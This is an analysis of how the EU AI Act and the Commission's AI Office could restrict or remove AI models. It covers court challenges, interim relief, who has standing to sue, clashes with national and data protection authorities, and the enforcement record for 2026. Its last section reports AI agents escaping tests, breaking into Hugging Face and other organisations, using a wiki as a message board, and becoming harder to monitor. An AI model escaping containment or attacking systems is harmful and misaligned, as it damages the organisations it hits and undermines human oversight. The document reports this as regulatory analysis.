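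A lab could try to close the gap by relying on people's Charter right to see their own file, which the European Commission cites in the preamble to its Proceedings Regulation. The Commission might answer that Article 8 of the regulation forbids access before preliminary findings, but that answer would be weak because Article 8 is about fining cases and cannot limit a Charter right. The lab should therefore get at least the main evidence against it, though perhaps not the whole file.

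The Commission would have good reason to offer more than the minimum. If it gave the lab the Commission's evaluation report and three or four weeks to respond, it would be much less likely to lose in court over procedure, and the delay would be small in a non-emergency case.

### Which court hears the case

A company challenges a national authority's order in that country's courts, under national rules. The deadline is generally one month in Germany and two months in France. In Germany, a challenge normally suspends the order unless a law or the authority makes it take effect immediately. In France it does not, so the company has to ask a judge to suspend the order. A start-up whose app is banned in both countries might therefore have to stop sales in France while it continues them in Germany.

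If the dispute depends on what the AI Act means, the national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, and a court of last instance normally must. The Court of Justice usually takes more than a year to answer.

A provider may also be able to sue at EU level if the Commission approves a national ban. In *CSF v Commission* (2015), an Italian manufacturer challenged a Commission decision upholding Denmark's ban on one of its machines. The decision was addressed to the member states, but the EU's lower court allowed the manufacturer to sue because the decision obliged other countries to act against the machine too. The manufacturer then lost on the merits.

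Only the EU's courts can annul a Commission decision, including one it takes through the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 169* confirms that all Commission decisions under the Act are open to review. A company starts in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It must sue within two months of learning of the decision, plus 10 days that court rules add for distance.

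The deadline for challenging the Proceedings Regulation directly in court passed in mid-October 2026. A provider that receives an interim measure can still argue that the Commission had no power to create such measures, because Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company challenge a general rule when an institution applies it to that company.

### Can a lab challenge a "request"?

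A provider can clearly challenge an interim measure, because the Commission has to adopt it "by decision". It is less certain whether a provider can challenge a removal request under Article 93. If the request is only an invitation, there is nothing for a court to annul.

The leading case is *IBM v Commission* (1981). The Commission had sent IBM a statement of objections, a document that sets out suspected breaches of competition law and asks for a reply. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul it. The Court refused because the document was only a step towards a later decision. The Court held that a company can challenge an act if it has binding legal effects and distinctly changes the company's legal position. The act's name and form do not normally matter.

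The Commission could argue that a removal request is also just a step in the procedure. Article 93 does not expressly oblige the provider to obey, and the Commission can impose a fine only after a separate procedure. The European Commission's text of the article also uses the words "by decision" for the Commission's power to make commitments binding, but not for its requests.

The lab has the better argument. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to carry out a requested measure, so a request to stop supplying a product changes what the lab can do without risking a penalty. By contrast, the statement of objections in *IBM* did not require IBM to change anything.

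The wording of related rules supports the same conclusion. When the AI Office sends a "simple request" for information about an AI system, it must tell the company that it does not have to answer, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Article 93 contains no similar requirement. The Proceedings Regulation also refers to a "decision requesting access" to a model, although the Act refers only to a request for access, so the Commission evidently accepts that a request can be a decision.

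A court would therefore probably hear a challenge to a request that names a measure and a deadline, but probably not a challenge to a letter in which the AI Office suggests that the lab consider a withdrawal. Many letters could fall between the two, particularly during a structured dialogue, so the lab would do well to ask the Commission in writing whether it must comply.

If the lab ignores the request, the Commission may start a fining case, and the lab will see the file only then. By that time, the two months for challenging the request may have passed, and the court could treat the request as final. A careful lab would therefore sue within the two months, even if it doubted that the court would hear the case. If a fining case followed, Article 8 of the Proceedings Regulation would allow the lab's advisers to use what they found in the file in the related court case.

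### Keeping the product on sale during the case

An order from the Commission stays in force while the General Court considers it. The lab can ask the court's president to suspend it, and has to show three things:

- **A plausible case:** at least one of its arguments against the order must look serious.
- **Urgency:** without a suspension, the lab itself would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
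- **The balance of interests:** the harm from keeping the order in force must outweigh the harm from suspending it.

Most companies fail to prove urgency. The courts usually treat lost income as reparable because the company can claim compensation later, unless the loss threatens its survival or would permanently change its position in the market. A large lab that earns a tenth of its income in the EU would struggle to show either. A small European lab with one model would find it easier, even if its model were just as dangerous. A lab cannot rely on its customers' losses to prove urgency, although the president can consider them when balancing the interests.

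In *Pfizer*, the case about antibiotics in animal feed, the court's president refused in June 1999 to suspend the ban, giving public health priority over the company's losses. The court did not decide the case until September 2002, more than three years later. If a lab won after a wait that long, it could sell its model again, but there would be little demand for it by then.

In September 2023, the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024 because a suspension could delay the achievement of the law's aims for years. The Commission could make the same argument in a case under the AI Act.

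The most encouraging precedent for a provider is *IMS Health v Commission* (2001). As an interim measure, the Commission had ordered IMS, a company that sold data on medicine sales, to let competitors license its method of dividing up the German market. The court's president suspended the measure because the Commission's legal theory was open to serious doubt and the harm to IMS might have been impossible to undo. An emergency order against a model would also rest on doubtful legal ground. But the Commission would issue such an order only if it saw a risk of serious damage, and IMS's data endangered nobody.

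A lab that receives an Article 93 request can also disobey it and sue. The model would stay available, but the lab would risk a fine. If the court annulled the request, the Commission could no longer fine the lab for ignoring it, but could still fine the lab for breaking other rules. A lab confident of winning might prefer this to asking for a suspension. It could not use the case to outlast the five-year limit on fines, because that limit stops running while a Commission decision is before the EU's courts.

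A provider that wins its case late may recover little money. To get damages from the EU, a company has to prove that a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it caused its loss. Schneider Electric claimed about €1.7 billion after the courts annulled the Commission's ban on its merger with Legrand, but recovered only a tiny part.

### How closely judges examine the evidence

EU judges decide questions of law for themselves, such as whether Article 93 requires an evaluation before removal. They are more reluctant to replace the Commission's view on a complex technical question, and instead ask whether the Commission made a manifest error, meaning one that makes its conclusion implausible.

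In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and supports the conclusion. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), about the import of a scientific microscope, the Court held that an authority with wide discretion must take particular care over procedure. It must examine all the relevant facts impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission lost because the experts it relied on lacked the necessary knowledge and the university had no chance to explain its position to them.

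If a lab challenged a Commission request to withdraw the hospital-hacking model, the judges would ask whether the testers understood the model, whether the Commission had considered that the model might have detected that it was being tested, and why filters would not be enough. They would not rerun the tests or decide which of two experts was right. The lab would have a stronger case if it showed that the Commission had ignored contrary results than if it argued that the Commission had given them too little weight.

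The courts have much more freedom over fines. Article 101(5) gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to EUR-Lex, Article 75c gives them the same power over fines and periodic penalties in cases about AI systems. If a lab had blocked most European users but missed some, the judges could reduce a €2 billion fine to €200 million.

Judges can change the amount of a fine, but they cannot rewrite a removal request, even though removal could cost the provider more. If they thought the Commission should have asked for better filters instead, they could only annul the request, or the part of it that went too far. The Commission could then issue a new request with better reasons.

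### Could anyone else sue?

A removal could hurt the start-up behind the tutoring app more than it hurts the lab, yet the start-up would probably have no right to challenge it. To challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else, a company generally has to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually.

Direct concern means that the decision itself changes the company's legal position and leaves no real choice about how to carry it out. The start-up could argue that the removal ends its right to use the model. The Commission would reply that the request binds only the lab and that the start-up's loss is commercial.

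Individual concern is even harder to show. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged a decision that kept the import duty high. The Court of Justice held that he could not sue, because anyone could import clementines. He needed to show that the decision affected him because of a quality or situation that set him apart from everyone else, as an addressee is set apart. Anyone can build a product on a popular model, so a start-up that is one of thousands of customers is in the importer's position. A hospital that uses the lab's chatbot has an even weaker case.

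A company with a special contract might succeed in a challenge. Paramount, the film studio, offered the Commission commitments not to enforce certain territorial limits in its contracts with broadcasters, and the Commission made them binding. Canal+, a French broadcaster with such a contract, had taken part in the Commission's procedure and challenged the decision. In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice annulled it because the Commission had not properly protected Canal+'s contractual rights. A firm with exclusive rights to a version of the lab's model could try a similar argument, and should send the Commission its objections early.

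Other customers can ask to join a case that the lab has brought if the result would directly affect them. They can support the lab's claim but cannot bring a different one, and if the lab obeys without suing, there is no case to join. A start-up could also sue the lab for breach of contract in a national court and argue that the Commission's request was unlawful. The national court would have to refer that question to the Court of Justice. However, the lab's terms of service would probably allow it to end access for legal reasons, in which case the start-up would lose without a ruling on whether the request was lawful.

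People who want a product removed can complain to a market surveillance authority, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms, but they have no right to an order. A company that builds on a model is in a slightly better position, because if its complaint led to a fining case, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case without a fine. CCIA Europe objected to this rule. If the Commission ignored the rule, the company could probably sue, but only to get a hearing. The Commission could still decide afterwards to leave the model on the market.

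## Would national authorities and the Commission clash?

Open conflict under the AI Act will probably be rare, because the Act usually gives only one authority the power to intervene and has the Commission decide disputes between countries. Delay is more likely, since a national authority worried about a lab's chatbot or model has to wait for the AI Office. But the Act does not stop authorities from using other laws, and Italy's data protection authority has already used its powers against two popular chatbots within days.

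### When two countries disagree

Suppose the Spanish authority bans the start-up's tutoring app because it reads pupils' emotions through their webcams. The Finnish authority has examined the same app and believes it only records where pupils are looking, which Article 5 does not prohibit.

If Finland objects to the ban, the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81 begins. The Commission can also start the procedure itself if it thinks the ban breaks EU law. The deadlines in SpringLex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024) depend on the alleged breach, and all of them run from Spain's notification of the ban:

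| | Prohibited practice, as in this case | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries can object | Within 30 days | Within 3 months |
| The Commission must decide | Within 60 days | Within 6 months |
| Time left for the Commission if the objection comes on the last day | 30 days | 3 months |

The Commission must consult the Spanish authority and the start-up, and evaluate the ban. Article 81 does not expressly require it to consult Finland, although it would be strange to leave out the country that objected.

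If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state, including Finland, must take "appropriate restrictive measures", such as withdrawing the app. If the Commission finds the ban unjustified, Spain must lift it. The Commission cannot replace the ban with a milder measure, but Spain could presumably issue a narrower order afterwards, for example one covering only the webcam feature.

Sometimes a system breaks the Act because its provider followed a flawed technical standard. If the Commission upholds a ban in such a case, it must also start the EU's procedure for challenging the standard, which can strip the standard of its legal effect.

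The Spanish ban stays in force during the procedure unless a Spanish court suspends it. Under Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, other authorities must presume that the app breaks the rules unless their own investigation has shown otherwise. Finland can therefore leave the app on sale. If Denmark has not examined the app, it would start from the Spanish finding but would still have to issue its own order to remove the app from the Danish market.

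Article 81 has no rule for a late decision. If the Commission missed its deadline, the ban would presumably continue in Spain without binding anyone else. The Commission could easily miss the 30-day deadline for a prohibited practice, because that is very little time to settle a technical dispute between two authorities that have both tested the product.

The procedure also doesn't let one country challenge another for being too lenient. If Finland examines the app and takes no action, its conclusion does not bind Spain, but Spain cannot use Article 81 to make Finland act. Spain has to ban the app at home first and wait for the ban to be extended to other countries.

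### A start-up's app with a fault in the model

A national authority does not need the Commission's permission to ban the photo app that makes nude pictures of real people. But if the fault comes from the underlying image model, other apps built on it may produce similar pictures. Only the Commission can order the model's developer to change the model.

Three provisions, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, connect the national authority to the Commission:

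- **Article 75(2)** covers general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. An authority that suspects such a system of breaking the Act must evaluate it together with the AI Office, and inform the AI Board and the other national authorities.
- **Article 75(3)** helps an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. After trying everything appropriate to get the information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.
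- **Article 88(2)** lets an authority ask the Commission to use its powers over the model.

Articles 75(2) and 75(3) depend on a high-risk use, so they will be of little help until December 2027. For the photo app, the authority would have to rely on Article 88(2), which sets no deadline for an answer.

The Commission might also have to refuse. The ban on such pictures applies to AI systems, not to models. If the image model poses no systemic risk, its developer's duties mainly concern documentation and copyright, and the developer may have met them all. The authority would then have to pursue the apps one at a time, even if the Commission agreed that the model was the problem.

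The national authority and the Commission could also disagree about who should fix the problem. The preamble to the Omnibus from the European Parliament and Council lists safeguards that only the model's developer can easily provide, such as cleaning the training data, and others that an app maker can add, such as output filters. The national authority could argue that the developer should have trained the model to refuse, while the Commission could argue that the start-up should have installed a filter. The start-up remains responsible for its own app in either case.

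If the national authority bans the app and another country objects, the Commission has to decide whether the ban is justified. Its own supervision of the model might then be in question. If it found that the start-up could have done nothing about a dangerous model, people could ask why the Commission's AI Office had not acted. The start-up could raise this in court, although it does not make the Commission's decision unlawful.

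### A lab's own chatbot

A national authority has less power when the same lab makes both the chatbot and the model. Suppose Belgian hospitals report that a lab's chatbot is pressuring seriously ill patients to stop taking their medicine. The Belgian authority cannot order the lab to change or withdraw the chatbot, so it sends the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a).

The authority must name the company in its request, describe the facts, identify the rules that the chatbot seems to break and give its reasons for suspecting a breach. Where relevant, it must also describe the harm. It sends the request through the single contact point that its country has designated for the Act.

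The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must keep the Belgian contact point informed of major developments, such as a fine or a recall.

The AI Office's exclusive competence has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. If Belgium had sent its request that day, the Office would have had until 2 December to answer. An investigation, which has no deadline, might not have started until then.

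While it waits, the Belgian authority could act against the chatbot's professional users, because the prohibitions in Article 5 cover the use of a system as well as its sale. If a Belgian clinic gave patients the manipulative chatbot, the authority could order the clinic to stop. The authority could not act against patients who use the chatbot on their own phones, because private users are not deployers.

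If the AI Office refused to act, the Belgian authority could not take over the case. The Belgian government could sue if the Office failed to answer in time. A refusal with reasons would be harder to challenge, because EU courts generally give the Commission wide discretion over which suspected breaches to pursue.

### What the member states wanted

Many governments saw these problems coming. A working paper of March 2026 from the European Parliament and Council file on the Omnibus collects 21 countries' comments on a draft from the previous month. The final law met some of their demands:

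| Country | What it asked for | Did the final law include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Leave the prohibitions in Article 5 to national authorities | No |
| Estonia | Limit the AI Office's exclusive competence to cross-border cases | No |
| Ireland | For very large platforms, let the AI Office act only if the company's home authority has not | No |
| Sweden | Let national authorities refuse requests for help that would overload them | No |
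| Germany | Keep existing specialist supervisors, particularly in finance | Partly, through the exception for financial institutions |
| Netherlands | Limit the AI Office to providers' duties and exempt several sensitive areas | Partly. Most deployers remain under national supervision, and some of the areas are exempt |
| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | Yes, through the right to send requests |

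The Netherlands warned of a "regulatory gap" if the AI Office declined a case that no national authority could take. The final law requires the Office to give reasons for declining, but it does not close the gap. The Dutch also expected the Office's workload to grow as smaller organisations learned to build general-purpose models, because the Office would then supervise those organisations' own products too.

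Germany objected that the supervisor would depend on who had developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. This criticism is fair, because two hiring tools could work the same way and pose the same risks, yet the AI Office would supervise one and a national authority the other, only because one company had trained its own model.

Austria doubted that the AI Office could be independent of politics. Ireland first wanted to see whether the similar division of work under the Digital Services Act had succeeded. Italy and Czechia worried about the word "undertaking", which stayed in the final law and decides whether two companies count as one for supervision. Italy feared that national authorities would interpret it differently and then argue with the AI Office over who was responsible.

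Despite opposition from others, Germany supported central supervision of the largest platforms and of systems from companies whose models have systemic risk, though it was still examining the details. Spain did not object to the central rule, and Sweden supported several of the changes. France had not yet taken a position.

Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described an earlier 226-page round of comments as part of a growing wish among governments to "regain control" over sensitive parts of the text. But the comments were negotiating positions, and a government that opposed centralisation in February 2026 may be glad in 2027 that it does not have to investigate a large American lab.

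### Authorities that use other laws

The AI Office has exclusive competence only over duties under the AI Act. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by SpringLex, leaves the powers of data protection authorities and equality bodies intact, and the Omnibus confirms this. A data protection authority can forbid a company to process personal data, which can amount to banning a chatbot because a chatbot has to process whatever its users type.

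On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case after seeing press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, it issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

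The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and set conditions for the service's return, according to the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). ChatGPT came back at the end of the month. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had by then promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give people in the EU a form for keeping their data out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also credits the ban with introducing age checks.

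In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision a year later.

The court held that the Garante was no longer the right authority, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its fining case.

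The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate. A pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when a company launches its product.

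OpenAI did not challenge the 2023 ban in this case, so the judgment does not say whether the ban was lawful.

The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked the companies behind the service what personal data they collected, why, and where they stored it. The app was missing from Italian app stores the next day, according to Reuters' *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*, so the Garante's later order did not cause its removal.

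The companies replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data. The order took effect as soon as the companies received it, and they could challenge it in court, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, describes this order as definitive, whereas the ChatGPT order was temporary.

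No court appears to have ruled on the DeepSeek order. The Cross-Border Data Forum wrote in March 2026 that the ban was still in place and had effectively kept the service out of the Italian market.

Italy's ban on DeepSeek may not have stopped everyone there from using the chatbot. In April 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a consumer protection case against DeepSeek (AGCM, 2025), more than two months after another Italian authority had ordered the company to stop handling Italians' data. The case ended with commitments from DeepSeek about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those commitments would make little sense if no Italian consumers could use the chatbot.

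### What the Rome judgment could mean for the AI Act

The judgment is about data protection and does not bind courts that apply the AI Act. But a similar dispute could easily arise, because a company can change its supervisor under the AI Act too.

Suppose the Spanish authority has been investigating the tutoring app for five months when the lab that made its model buys the start-up. The app now falls under the AI Office, but the Act does not say what happens to the Spanish case. If a court followed the reasoning from Rome, Spain would have to hand the case over unless it had already made a final decision. A start-up could also come under the AI Office if it retrained the lab's model so heavily that it became the provider of a new model.

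Few companies would go to such lengths just to avoid a national authority. The greater danger is that an authority misunderstands a company's structure, or overlooks how much the company has changed a model, and discovers years later that it had no power to act. The Court of Rome annulled the OpenAI fine 16 months after the Garante imposed it. A national authority would therefore be wise to ask the AI Office to confirm who is responsible before starting a long investigation.

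The GDPR also has exceptions that the AI Act lacks. As the Tribunale di Roma explained, an authority that does not lead a case can still act in three situations:

- The matter concerns only its own country.
- It urgently needs to protect people's rights.
- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.

Article 75 of the AI Act contains none of these exceptions for systems that the AI Office supervises. Even if a lab's chatbot harmed people only in Belgium, the danger was urgent, and the AI Office declined to act, the Belgian authority could not order the lab to withdraw it. This avoids contradictory orders but removes the safeguard against a central authority that is slow or unwilling to act.

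For the largest labs, even the data protection route is now narrower than it was in 2023. OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland, so the Garante would normally have to leave a new ChatGPT case to the Irish authority. It could still use the urgency exception, but only in Italy and for at most three months. Three months would have been enough in 2023, when OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

### How likely is a clash?

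National authorities and the Commission have different priorities. If a chatbot contributes to several deaths in one country, the public there will expect the national authority to act. The Commission has to consider users and businesses in all 27 member states, and may want months of testing before it acts. A minister told that the national authority has no power over the chatbot may well ask which other authority does.

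Data protection law gives reason for pessimism about cross-border cases. In 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force. By March 2026, only the Garante had published a final decision on the launch period, according to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, and the court had just annulled it. The article suggests that OpenAI's move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen some of the other investigations.

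AI agents could make it even harder to tell who is responsible. One company may develop the model, another the agent and a third the tools the agent uses. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this complicates the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities and could delay action.

However, the AI Act avoids one cause of the delays seen in data protection cases. Under the GDPR, the lead authority has to share its draft decision with the other authorities concerned and deal with their objections. The AI Office has to notify national authorities before it restricts a system, and consult them where appropriate, but it can then decide alone. A lack of staff or evidence may still slow it down.

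National authorities also have practical reasons to cooperate. They need the AI Office's information about models, and those that have never tested a large model are unlikely to want a public dispute with an authority that has. The AI Board brings them together regularly, so they can discuss a planned ban before anyone has to object formally. If the disagreement remains, the Commission decides under Article 81, subject to review by the courts.

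A central authority can also reassure the others by getting results quickly, even without a formal decision. Cross-Border Data Forum gives two examples from 2024. The Irish data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. The authority also took X to court over the training of its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using EU users' posts. If the AI Office obtained similar promises within weeks, most national authorities would have little reason to look for another law to act under.

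The most likely clash is therefore between the AI Office and an authority that does not apply the AI Act. A data protection authority might block a chatbot while the AI Office is still discussing filters with the lab. The lab could also receive incompatible orders, because the AI Office can require it to keep all the data needed for an investigation, while a data protection authority might require it to delete some of the conversations in that data.

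EU law partly answers this question. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Germany's competition authority could examine whether Meta had broken the GDPR, but had to consult the data protection authorities and could not contradict their decisions. A court would probably expect similar cooperation between the AI Office and a data protection authority. In the example, they could agree that the lab should restrict access to the conversations, keep them as evidence, and delete them once the investigation ends. But the duty to cooperate would not necessarily stop a data protection authority from acting first in an emergency. The Garante issued an order against DeepSeek two days after first questioning it.

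## Would the EU use these powers on a widely used model?

The Commission will probably not take a widely used model off the European market in the next two years. It is more likely to accept a promise from the lab, limit one dangerous function or impose a fine. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission questioned dozens of companies and said publicly that it could recall models, but it does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any.

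### The first four months

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. These two labs have drawn the most attention from the Commission, so the removal of another company's model would be surprising. National authorities may have done more. They must tell the public when they ban a system, but a ban on a little-known app in one country could easily go unnoticed in the others.

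The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect, by sending letters to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and risks a fine for not replying only after that second request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

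Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered copyright and safety. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

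That question followed several incidents involving AI models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Cornelißen recounts that in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used someone else's wiki as a message board, and researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

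At the end of July, the Commission was still only talking to the two labs, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, according to Cornelißen. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters there had been "many losses of control recently", according to *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story in The Star.

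Regnier went further on 11 September, saying it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. He was answering a journalist who had asked whether the AI Act gave the Commission any means to act, and he did not say that it was preparing a recall, though news reports treated his remarks as a threat.

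In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Both American labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. In November, the Commission asked both labs how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

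Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both labs could open that month or in January. If they took as long as the Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act, a decision would come in late 2028.

### Do the escapes give the Commission a case?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an anonymous Commission official told Euronews "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, telling Euronews it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent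 into service when the agent escapes from a test.

Scannell has the better argument if the model is not yet on sale. When an agent escapes and breaks into a server, the lab has not supplied it to the server's owner, so the escape does not put the model on the market. The comparison with a virus is a good reason for legislators to cover escapes, but under the Act, where a model causes damage does not determine whether it has been put on the market.

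His argument is weaker if the model is already on sale. According to Stan, one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already supplying Sol in the EU, it had to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks, and an escape in a laboratory is evidence of what the model can do elsewhere. The Commission could ask what OpenAI changed in the product after learning about the escape, without having to regulate the test itself.

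A late incident report would be easier to prove. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed the episode, and Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. If the incident was serious enough to require a report and OpenAI sent it weeks late, the dates alone could prove a breach. That could justify a fine, but it would be a poor reason to withdraw a model.

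None of these incidents is a strong basis for removal. An unreleased model can't be withdrawn, and if the model is on sale, the lab can say that the danger came from the test. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated new security breaches*, OpenAI attributed one incident to a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, that let the agents connect to the internet. The Commission would have to show that the version customers use could do similar damage under ordinary conditions, which would probably require its own evaluation.

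If the investigations Bloomberg expects are proceedings that may lead to a fine, opening them would also prevent the Commission from ordering interim measures in the same case. It could still request removal under Article 93.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people at the end of July. In June, Virkkunen said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. These people have to read the labs' replies, follow up incidents, test models and prepare cases that can withstand a court challenge.

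The AI Office has some help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, how well people can still monitor them, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, Mätzler reports. The European Commission put out a tender for more technical help on AI safety, part of which covers evaluating agents.

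This is probably enough for one or two big cases at a time, so the Office has reason to start with breaches it can prove from documents, such as a missing risk assessment. It also has reason to leave disputes over a model's behaviour for later, and a removal would usually involve such a dispute.

National readiness matters less for a widely used model than for products that other companies build, because only the Commission can act against the model and the lab's own chatbot. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and several missed the deadline. Some have evidently begun work, since the member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November, according to Uuk. A country without a working authority cannot ban a harmful app itself and would have to wait for another country to act.

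### Why the Commission might hold back

**Reliance on a few models.** The Commission would find it awkward to remove a model of the kind it had spent months trying to obtain. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available to the EU. When the American order of June cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, the Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against US partners and allies, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul*, which relays Reuters.

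The European Commission (2026) wants the EU to keep investing in its own advanced AI. Until that investment produces a real alternative, removing one foreign model would mostly send customers to another foreign lab. Still, the EU depends more on having some leading model than on having any particular one. Removing a lab's newest model while its older ones stayed available would hurt much less than removing all of the lab's models.

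**Pressure from the United States.** The AI Office's new powers could worsen already tense relations between American AI companies and the Commission, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In December 2025, eleven days after the Commission fined X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Spotify, SAP and Mistral as examples. Even a modest fine can bring a trade dispute closer, and removing a leading American model would be far more provocative.

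The Commission also wants Washington's cooperation on AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened President Trump. On the other hand, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. Washington will find it harder to call the EU's inquiry discriminatory while an American regulator is asking the same companies similar questions.

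If a lab offers a milder measure, such as a new filter or limiting access to vetted customers, then before requesting removal the Commission has to explain why that would not be enough. The lab can make this offer at any time, including the day before the request. A lab that wants to keep selling its model will nearly always offer something, so the Commission would reach full removal only if the lab refused to compromise or could not control the model.

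### Why it might act anyway

More incidents are likely. Virkkunen has said so, according to the same *Financial Times* report, and members of the scientific panel told her that many may go unreported. So far, the known victims are mainly organisations whose computers the agents broke into, and Virkkunen said in October that the current risks are mostly in cybersecurity. If an escaped agent shut down a European hospital, the Commission would have to explain why the model was still on sale, and a trade dispute would seem a much weaker reason to wait.

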